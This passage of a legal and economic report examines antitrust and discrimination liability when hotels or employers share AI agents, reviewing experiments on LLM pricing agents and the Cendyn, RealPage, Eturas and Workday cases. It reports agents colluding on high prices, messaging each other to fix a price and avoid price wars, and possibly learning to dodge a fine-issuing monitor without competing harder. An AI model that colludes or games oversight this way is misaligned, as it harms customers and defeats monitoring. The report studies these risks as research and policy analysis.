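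A firm could hardly predict these effects by reading its own prompt, and asking the model is no more reliable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, the reply was that it would not.

### Newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the prompt about profitability. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The median was 1.72, closer to the midpoint between those two prices.

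Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a similar result with a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one of them had instructions to maximise only its current profit.

Two patient agents running GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, charged 57% more than the competitive price. A monopolist in Fish and colleagues' market would charge only 31% more, so these agents probably set their prices above the most profitable level. High prices can therefore come from poor judgement as well as successful coordination.

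### Sellers on the same model and on different ones

If sharing a model caused the high prices, sellers that used different models should compete harder. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four sellers and the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times and scored the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopolist's profit.

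| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The choice of model mattered more than whether the sellers shared one. Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit across all the mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude sellers captured more when mixed together than either did in single-model markets. Only the market with one seller on each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. The GPT sellers' score was negative because they charged so much that customers stopped buying, not because they competed hard.

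In most pairings of different models, the model that kept prices up didn't earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small difference gave DeepSeek noticeably higher profits. An investigator looking for the firm that raised the price would find one that gained less than its rivals.

Other experiments also suggest that using different models is an unreliable safeguard. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of firms decide how much of two goods to produce. They took this market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models divided the goods between them instead of competing for both. According to Lee's summary, pairs that used models from different companies coordinated about as much as pairs on the same model. Keppo and colleagues paired a large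 version of DeepSeek's model with a smaller one, and the price stayed 21% above the competitive level. When a language model instead faced an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, prices never settled and stayed only 2% to 8% above that level.

More sellers may bring prices closer to the competitive level, but by less than the published figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. They appear to have measured all of these against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers join. If demand was the same as in Lee's market, as seems likely, prices were about 23% above the competitive level with four agents and at least 14% above it with five.

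### How the user sets up the agent

The same model can also produce high or low prices depending on how its user sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a new price every round and saw the full price history of both firms still kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing every 25 rounds, using summaries of past results, ended near the competitive price.

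The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with less extreme competition. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed the rival when agents saw its prices and the full history, but at most 6% did when agents saw only summaries without the rival's prices. Individual runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

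Keppo and colleagues found something similar when they hid the rival's past prices from one of two agents. The average price fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. They present this as support for the Justice Department's case against RealPage, but the comparison is loose because the rival had charged the hidden prices openly, while the department objected to the pooling of confidential lease data.

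### Identical answers, learned coordination and agreement

Competing agents can set the same high price because they run the same model, have learned to respond to each other, or have agreed on it, but Section 1 forbids only agreement.

The clearest case of uniform output comes from the opening round of Lee's markets, before any seller had seen a price. All 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. The sellers had no contact and had learned nothing about each other, but they had received essentially the same instructions. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit at that price.

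Coordination takes longer to appear because each agent has to react to what the other has done. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, an agent with the prompt about profitability tended to charge 0.10 more after a round in which its rival charged 1 more. With the reminder about lower prices, the increase was only 0.02. Responding this way rewards a rival for high prices and punishes it for low ones, which is how economists expect firms to keep prices up without an agreement.

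Lee's sellers mostly did not show this pattern once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut them. Prices stayed high largely because the agents had stopped reacting, without any threat of retaliation.

To agree, agents need some way to make and accept a proposal. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that could talk to each other proposed and accepted a price of 15 in the first turn, and spoke of working together and avoiding price wars. The same conversation between people would be direct evidence of a cartel. Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

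Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested how messages between sellers affect prices. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded units of metal, each worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. Sellers that could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, though the margins of error overlap.

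The sellers that exchanged messages nevertheless earned less, 451 in total compared with 613, perhaps because their higher asking prices led to fewer sales. A cartel among people breaks the law even if it fails to make money. The experiment can't settle whether a promise between two firms' agents counts as an agreement between the firms.

### Instructions, monitoring and fines

Several teams also tried to restore competition, with very different results.

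| Experiment | Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | An instruction not to collude | Average price | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A written ban on collusion | Coordination, rated 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Monitoring and fines | Coordination, rated 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Monitoring of sellers' messages | Average trade price | 90.52 | 86.24 |
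| Agrawal and colleagues | The same, with pressure from the CEO to raise margins | Average trade price | 96.26 | 96.16 |

When instructed not to collude, the GPT-5-mini agents cut their price almost to cost, far below what ordinary competition would produce. A firm that wanted to make money would probably delete the instruction.

The written ban hardly worked, even though GPT-5-mini was one of the three models in that experiment too. The difference may be that each firm in this market could make one of the two goods more cheaply, so concentrating on that good may have looked like sensible business rather than dividing the market.

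Monitoring with fines was more effective. A program tracked what the firms produced and could fine them between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, or suspend them. The share of runs with severe coordination fell from 50% to 5.6%. But the program checked for concentration and specialisation, the same two features the researchers used to rate the runs, so the agents may have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered fines without competing much harder.

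In the metal market, an overseer read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were told they could lose their licences for colluding. This monitoring lowered prices, but it made almost no difference when the prompt also included a message from the CEO threatening to "decommission" agents with poor margins. A firm's commercial instructions could therefore cancel out a safeguard even if its managers never mentioned collusion.

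### When many firms make the same mistake

Firms that share a model may also share its errors. Researchers developed this idea for decisions such as hiring and lending, where the harm falls on the person every firm rejects. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more random errors.

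Suppose three employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs err independently, all three reject one qualified applicant in 1,000. If the employers share one program, all three reject 100 in 1,000. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would find the problem by checking its own results.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors studied what they call outcome homogenization, in which different systems fail the same people. They found that systems trained on the same data seemed more likely to do this, then tested systems built on the same foundation model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites their work to support the view that sharing a foundation model makes this kind of exclusion worse.

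The exclusion can also be arbitrary. Several models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant, who then loses every job because the employers happened to choose a model that rejects them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues on ethical grounds that the developers of widely used models therefore bear "greater responsibilities of care", a duty that antitrust law does not impose.

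Employers could choose different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are strongly correlated, and warned that applicants could be shut out systematically. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), more than half of the models tested made the same mistake in about 13% of the error cases for one type of qualification, and the figure for the other type was similar. An applicant whom one model wrongly rejects would often do better with another, but some would fail with most models.

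No one in these hiring studies coordinated, and an employer gains nothing when a competitor rejects the same good applicant. In pricing, however, a shared mistake can raise profits. In the earlier two-hotel example, if only one hotel overestimates the right price and charges 40, it earns 2,133 instead of 2,222. If both do, each earns 2,400 and has little reason to look for the error.

### What simulated markets leave out

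In these experiments, the agents' prices take effect without a manager's approval, but Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change and waits for a person to accept it. A manager would probably notice a price so high that sales collapsed, as in the markets stuck at 3.00, but might willingly approve a less extreme price that still harmed customers.

The experiments also fix the number of sellers. In a real market, high prices could attract a new competitor, which might undercut the others or use no AI. Opening an online shop is easier than putting up an apartment building, so the experiments probably overstate the danger more for online retail than for rental housing.

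Most of the experiments give every seller essentially the same prompt, while real firms write their own and keep them private. Fish and colleagues also tested their two prompts against each other. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt warned about profitability charged less than it had against a seller with the same prompt, and earned less than its rival. Firms therefore have some reason to choose prompts that favour undercutting, and prices would fall as firms learned this from experience.

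Demand in the simulations follows a simple formula. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added small random changes and products of unequal quality, but a hotel also has to deal with seasons, cancellations and a limited number of rooms. Keppo and colleagues' agents needed 195 rounds on average to settle on a high price. For a hotel that changes its rates daily, 195 rounds would take more than six months, and demand would shift several times in that period.

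Evidence from real markets would be more useful than another simulation. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but as of January 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

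## What the record implies for firms that share a general-purpose AI agent

A hotel can now automate its prices without specialised pricing software by giving a foundation model its bookings, a page of instructions and access to its reservation system. The model then works as an agent, a program that chooses its own steps to complete a task. If neighbouring hotels set up the same model in the same way, guests may pay high prices much as they allegedly did in the Cendyn cases, but more companies could be responsible.

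Cendyn and RealPage each supplied the pricing software, held their clients' data and sold the advice. With a general-purpose agent, a developer trains the model, and a separate application vendor may build a pricing or hiring product on top of it. The user is still the firm that takes its decision from the product. The pricing rulings all concern specialised software, so any account of how they would apply to a general-purpose agent is an inference.

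### What each company knows, controls and earns

| | Model developer | Application vendor | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Who buys access to the model, but often not which of them compete | Which clients compete and what data each supplies | Its own data, and whatever the vendor has told it about rivals |
| Control | Training and updates | The agent's instructions, its objective and the data it can search | Price limits, overrides and whether to use the agent at all |
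| Payment | Usually by the amount of text the model processes | A subscription, or a share of revenue or savings | The profit from the price |

What the developer knows probably matters most. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit describes a Section 1 agreement as, among other things, a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A developer that sells access to a million businesses may not know that seven of them are hotels on the same beach. Its position would be worse if it learned that a vendor had told the model to stop hotels undercutting each other, and kept supplying the model anyway. Even then, knowing about a customer's wrongdoing doesn't normally amount to joining it, so plaintiffs would look for evidence that the developer encouraged the scheme or had a stake in the result.

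The developer has a great deal of technical control, because one update could change every hotel's prices overnight. But the vendor usually chooses what the agent maximises and which records it can read, and it also knows that its clients compete.

A vendor that takes a share of revenue has a motive to raise room prices even if its clients have agreed on nothing. A developer that charges by the amount of text lacks that motive, because it earns the same whether a room costs $100 or $200. But a small fee doesn't limit a conspirator's liability, and the developer may be the richest company involved, so plaintiffs have a reason to sue it, though they would still have to prove that it took part in the conspiracy.

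One company can also have two of these roles. A developer that sells its own pricing agent is also in the vendor's position. A hotel group that builds an agent and licenses it to other hotels would be in a worse position, because it would be setting its competitors' prices, as Masonite did with hardboard. A court could then treat each licence as an agreement between competitors.

### Four ways to share an agent

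The exposure in this table is an inference from the rulings on pricing software.

| Arrangement | Model developer | Application vendor | Users | Likely basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals separately run one model on their own prompts and data | Very low | None involved | Low | Separate evidence that the users agreed |
| A vendor tunes a model on rivals' confidential data | Low, unless it knows of the scheme | High | High if they knew of the exchange | The exchange itself, or price fixing inferred from it |
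| Agents set prices and no human can intervene | Low | Unsettled | Unsettled, but high if they knew that rivals had done the same | Delegation to a common agent |
| A vendor promises to keep a client in line with its rivals | Low | High | High if they accepted knowing that rivals had the same offer | An invitation to join a common scheme |

### Separate prompts on the same model

Suppose seven hotels on one beach each buy access to the same model. Each writes its own instructions and gives the model only its own bookings and the rates its neighbours publish. The closest ruling, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, favours all seven. Competitors may use the same service provider, and a court in the Ninth Circuit can't combine their separate contracts to find a restraint of trade. Judge Bea also wrote that a business need not "turn a blind eye to information" because its competitors have it too.

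The developer has an even better defence than Cendyn had, because it hasn't sold the hotels pricing advice as such. The hotels' prices could still end up above the competitive level, as prices did in most of the experiments with language models. The guests would have no claim under Section 1 unless they could show an agreement in some other way.

The firms' prompts might be evidence of an agreement. Suppose the local hotel association circulates a recommended prompt that tells the agent never to undercut a neighbour by more than 2%, and the hotels agree to start from it. This would closely resemble the car dealers' price list that the Ninth Circuit condemned in 1960, so the hotels probably couldn't defend themselves by showing that each was free to edit the prompt. But if each hotel had found the same prompt on a public website and used it without consulting the others, this would only be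 parallel conduct.

The shared model might count as a common pricing algorithm under California's AB 325 because it uses competitors' published rates, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

### A model tuned on rivals' confidential data

If a vendor collects the seven hotels' private bookings and fine-tunes one model on all of them, the vendor is clearly exposed to liability, and so is each hotel that supplied data knowing that the others were doing the same. In *Container*, the Supreme Court treated a reciprocal exchange of prices as concerted action in itself. The Third Circuit treats such an exchange as evidence from which a court can infer price fixing. It cites a 2011 article by William Kovacic and co-authors that calls passing information between competitors a "super plus factor", meaning especially strong evidence of collusion.

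If the hotels agreed only to pool their data, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask whether the exchange had harmed competition. If they also agreed to charge the prices the model recommended, it would apply the per se rule.

A hotel might not know that the vendor pools its data with other hotels' data. If the vendor promised to keep the data separate and broke that promise, the hotel did not agree to the pooling. If the vendor deceived all seven hotels, there may be no conspiracy, because Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties and the vendor acted alone. The hotels could sue the vendor for breach of contract, but guests who paid higher prices because of the pooling might have no Section 1 claim against anyone.

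A hotel can also learn about the vendor's other clients after it signs up. A hotel that was the vendor's only client on the beach in 2026 might be one of seven by 2028. If it renewed its contract after the vendor had announced the others, it would have a harder time saying that it had bought the tool alone.

If the model developer runs the fine-tuning on its own computers without looking at the data, it is much like the owner of a warehouse where the vendor keeps its files, and it has probably not joined anything.

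### When memory, logs and training amount to pooling

A vendor can pool data without fine-tuning a model on it. Many agents have a memory, where they save notes from one task to read during later ones. Suppose a hotel's agent notes that Saturday sold out at $180. If only that hotel's agent can read the note, it is no different from an entry in a manager's diary. But if the vendor keeps all its clients' notes in one collection, a neighboring hotel's agent may read the note and raise its own price. This is pooling in nearly its plainest form, because the second hotel's recommendation now depends on a private fact about the first.

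Pooling happens when something in one client's log changes what a competitor's agent recommends. One company can store the logs for every hotel on the beach without pooling them. Pooling can also happen without any training. An engineer might read the logs, notice that hotels charging $180 on Saturdays still fill up, and write in the shared instructions that lower Saturday rates are usually a mistake. Every client would then benefit from its rivals' bookings. An expert who inspected the software would find only an ordinary sentence of advice, so a court would also need to know where the engineer got the idea.

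Training on competitors' data is a matter of degree. When a model is tuned on data from seven neighbouring hotels, each hotel supplies about a seventh of the examples, and the model can learn how full the hotels on that beach get in July. A general model trained on conversations with millions of customers may also absorb some of the hotels' bookings, but it is more likely to learn that families book early for school holidays than what one hotel charged last Saturday. RealPage's consent decree makes a similar distinction by allowing some training on competitors' old data, mostly without local detail. The decree binds only RealPage, but a vendor looking for a cautious standard could start with it.

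Even when users' information has clearly been pooled, this does not prove that they agreed to pool it. If seven hotels accepted a developer's standard terms, which let it train on customers' conversations, without thinking about each other, their conduct would be hard to describe as an exchange. None of them could have expected to gain much from a rival's records in such a large training set. A shared memory that the vendor advertises to local hotels is very different, because each hotel is then buying access to rivals' information as part of the product.

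### Agents that no human can overrule

A hotel might have no human able to intervene because it runs its own agent unattended overnight, or because it has signed a contract that gives the vendor's agent the final say over its prices. The hotel could switch off the unattended agent in the morning, so only the contract is a binding delegation. *Gibson* left open whether one hotel acting alone could break the law by signing one. If seven hotels sign such contracts and each knows about the others, the arrangement looks much more like *Masonite*, and both the vendor and the hotels could be liable.

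Without human control, the hotels also couldn't defend themselves by showing that they routinely departed from the recommended prices. But a compliance rate of 100% is weaker evidence of a common plan than it seems, because it follows automatically from how each hotel set up the agent. The useful evidence would be why each hotel gave up control and what it knew about its competitors when it did.

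Agents that can send messages create a harder problem. Suppose two hotels' agents contact each other to arrange a transfer of overbooked guests, and promise each other not to charge less than $200. No employee of either hotel knew, so it is unclear who made the "conscious commitment" that Section 1 requires. But a company can be liable when a sales manager fixes prices, even if its directors had forbidden it, and it would be strange if the company could avoid liability by replacing the manager with software.

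A discrimination ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), supports this view. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that courts look at the function a firm has delegated, not at whether a person or a program carries it out. Her reasoning rests on the wording of other statutes, so an antitrust court could use it only as an analogy. The hotels' legal position would be much worse if a manager read the messages the next morning and left the agents running. The vendor could also face liability if it had built the channel for competitors' agents to discuss prices.

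### A promise to keep clients in line with rivals

Vendors of pricing agents will naturally mention competitors in their advertising, and a promise to track published rates so that a client never loses a guest by accident is an offer to help that client compete. But a vendor that tells seven hotels they are all getting the same agent, so none needs to discount again, is inviting them to stop competing. That pitch resembles the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, MultiPlan's alleged talk of "alignment" and what Cendyn allegedly told the Atlantic City hotels. It can count against the vendor even if the agent uses no confidential data.

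The hotels risk liability if they signed up knowing that their rivals had received the same pitch. A hotel that saw only the first pitch, or didn't know who else was buying, has not accepted an invitation to act together. The developer normally wouldn't know about either pitch.

If every hotel refused, there would be no agreement and so no violation of Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against the vendor, because it can treat an invitation to fix prices as an unfair method of competition even when nobody accepts it.

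Many firms neither accept nor refuse such an invitation, and European law gives their silence more weight. Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran an online booking system for travel agencies. It set a common cap on the discounts agencies could offer through the system, announced the cap in the system's internal messages, and enforced it by technical means (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017). Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

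The agencies had not necessarily spoken to one another, so the Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether they had taken part in a concerted practice. EU competition law forbids concerted practices, which are looser forms of coordination, as well as agreements. The Court ruled in *Eturas and Others v Lietuvos Respublikos konkurencijos taryba* (2016) that an agency could be presumed to have taken part if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself. Evidence that Eturas had sent the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

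A&L Goodbody's *Competition Law in the Online Environment* lists several ways an agency could rebut the presumption: sending Eturas a "clear and express objection", reporting the cap to the authorities and, possibly, systematically giving larger discounts. Agencies could give larger discounts in the system only if they took extra technical steps. This option closely resembled the override permissions in the hotel cases, and the presumption applied to the agencies despite it.

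Suppose a vendor tells its hotels in an update notice that from Monday its agent will never go more than 5% below the local average. In Europe, a hotel that read the notice and kept using the agent could have to prove that it hadn't joined a common scheme. In the United States, guests would have to persuade a court that the notice and the hotel's continued use showed an agreement. They could cite *Interstate Circuit*, in which the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from similar facts, but no formal presumption would help them. If an unannounced change to the model happened to stop the agent undercutting, even the European presumption would probably not apply, because the hotels wouldn't have known about the change.

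### Workday and liability without an agreement

Discrimination law can hold a software vendor responsible even if its customers had no agreement with one another. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software handles and screens job applications for employers, and was rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

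Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. The federal laws he relied on apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In 2024, Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin dismissed the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday didn't find candidates for anyone.

Lin gave an example to show why the vendor itself should be liable. Suppose a vendor designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer that didn't know couldn't be accused of intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

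Guests could face much the same gap if a vendor secretly pooled hotels' data, but the agency theory doesn't close it in antitrust law. An employer that rejects applicants because of race breaks the law on its own, so a court can hold its agent responsible for doing the same thing. But a hotel that raises its price on its own breaks no law, so treating the vendor as the hotel's agent gives guests no violation to attribute to the vendor unless they can also show that the hotels were acting together.

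The two areas of law also treat the number of customers differently. The Ninth Circuit refused to add up Cendyn's separate licences. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treated many employers' use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" and allowed applicants over forty to join one age discrimination claim, even though employers gave the recommendations different weight. Their theory is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended that.

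When many employers use the same model, one applicant can lose every job for the same reason. Lin compared Mobley's record to that of a hundred qualified applicants all failing at one employer. A ruling for the applicants could therefore hold a shared vendor liable for an effect that no single employer would notice.

A model developer is further from the decision than Workday. Lin wrote that a spreadsheet company is not an employer's agent if the employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. A general-purpose model that an employer asks to rank a hundred CVs clearly does more than a spreadsheet. But the developer may never have taken on hiring for anyone, and it might not know the employer was using the model this way. A developer that sells the same model as a recruitment agent would have a much weaker argument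 that it is not the employer's agent.

### Where the Workday case stands

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 6 March 2026 Lin issued an order that led the applicants to revise their claims under California law. HR Dive (2026) reports that they filed a new complaint later that month, arguing that Workday designs and controls its tools from its headquarters in California. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that Lin accepted this argument in June and let them bring the state claims for applicants nationwide.

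In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the applicants' request to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also asked Judge Lin to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that a court would have to examine each job separately to find out whether it acted as the employer's agent. The hotels similarly argued that they kept the final say over their prices. Lin rejected a version of Workday's argument in 2025 because a tool can take part in a decision without making it alone, but she was applying a lenient standard and will now look more closely at the evidence.

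Two of Workday's other points are more damaging. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says the applicants report the same results, rejection or no reply, both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than the missing analysis would be. If 5% of applicants got an interview without the tool and 4% with it, the tool would have eliminated a fifth of the interviews, but nearly everyone in both groups would still report rejection or silence. To do the missing analysis, the applicants need interview rates by age, which are in the employers' records.

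According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court refused in May and July 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The employers own the data, and Workday keeps it in separate, password-protected accounts that it can't freely access under its contracts. The rulings may have left the applicants without the evidence they most need, although they could still seek it from employers.

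### Whether sharing a model should be enough

Some critics want antitrust law to move closer to discrimination law by acting on results without proof of an agreement. They point out that one model can raise many firms' prices as a cartel would, without any understanding between the firms. Chen's 2026 proposal to regulate the structure of pricing systems goes in this direction, as does Sethi's 2026 argument that algorithms make a remedy easier. A judge can order a company to remove a rule from its software, but can't sensibly order a manager to stop thinking about how rivals will react.

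The Third Circuit was sympathetic to part of this. It said it did not disagree with researchers who doubt that existing antitrust law is fully equipped for new technology, and it described the law's goal as preserving "independent centers of decision-making". Seven hotels that get their prices from one model may be only formally independent. But the court still required an agreement, and called a warning against making shared software illegal across an industry "well taken".

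The Ninth Circuit put the opposing case more strongly, warning that a rule against sharing a provider could leave some firms with worse advice. The problem is greater with foundation models, because only a few companies make the best ones. A ban would also make a hotel's liability depend on other hotels' choices, which it can't control. A hotel that chose a model in January, when no neighbour used it, could be breaking the law in June because six others had since chosen it.

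Harrington finds that a provider charging a flat fee adds no average markup when firms buy independently, which gives the courts some economic support. This finding is less reassuring about agents that learn to respond to each other, which his main model leaves out. But the experiments with such agents don't support a ban on sharing either, because mixing models often did little to restore competition.

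Enforcers also disagree. In its 2025 statement in the MultiPlan case, the US Department of Justice took a broad view of what counts as an agreement, but it did not propose dropping the requirement that there be one. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is defending a law that treats landlords as having agreed just because they follow certain software. A judge has blocked that rule for now.

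A narrower rule would fit the evidence better than a ban on shared models. A legislature could forbid vendors from maximising their clients' joint profit, or from using one client's confidential data to advise a competitor, whether or not the clients knew. This rule would cover secret pooling and put the duty on the company that can change the software. It wouldn't help guests when separate agents learn on their own to keep prices high. Nobody has yet shown how to ban that without also banning ordinary reactions to a competitor's price.

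### Contracts, separate data and useful records

For now, a firm that wants to share an agent safely should first look at how the agent handles its data. Morgan Lewis advises companies to consider the risks of any tool that takes in current, nonpublic information from several businesses. The firm can ask for a clause that forbids the vendor from using its data for anyone else, whether through training, shared memory or staff who read the logs. AvalonBay escaped the District of Columbia's case against RealPage because its contract contained a similar promise. With a general-purpose agent, the vendor needs the same promise from the model developer, because a clause that binds only the vendor doesn't stop the developer from training on the firm's data.

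The software should also actually keep clients' data separate. Workday persuaded the court that it did not possess its customers' records, even though it stored them on its servers, partly because they were in separate, password-protected accounts. That dispute was about the duty to hand over evidence, not liability, but the same design would help a pricing vendor show that one client's agent can't access another's bookings. Yardi won in California largely because its source code supported a similar claim.

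The contract should specify what the agent maximises and require notice before an update changes how it responds to competitors. Users should be able to override the agent without being penalised or scored for it, and to leave without losing their own records. Morgan Lewis warns that a formal right to override is not enough if the firm nearly always accepts the agent's price and the vendor makes refusal difficult.

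A firm that receives a sales pitch about avoiding price wars should object in writing. Such an objection is valuable in Europe because of *Eturas*, and in the United States a dated objection would help to show that the firm had not accepted an invitation to collude. The objection would help much less if the firm then bought the product and followed its prices.

Morgan Lewis also recommends that a firm record why it made its own pricing decisions and how the tool benefits customers. An agent can write a plausible reason for every price, but many reasons from the same model are poor evidence that anyone at the hotel made an independent choice. A short note from the manager who chose the agent, explaining what it was for and what limits the hotel set, would be more convincing. The hotel should also keep the instructions, the model version, the documents the agent retrieved and its messages.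 These records could hurt a hotel that colluded, but without them an innocent hotel may struggle to explain a price its agent set two years earlier.

Strydom explains that screening on criteria an employer chose for itself falls outside the group claim against Workday, so an employer that takes more control may have to defend its criteria alone. An employer also can't assume that the vendor will share its tests. The court let Workday withhold its bias testing of one feature because Workday's lawyers had used the results to give legal advice.

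Users therefore need to run their own tests. An employer can compare how often the agent recommends older and younger applicants with similar experience. A hotel can give its agent data from a hundred past nights and check how often it would have undercut a neighbouring hotel. If the agent never does so, even when half the rooms are empty, the hotel should find out why and record any changes it makes.
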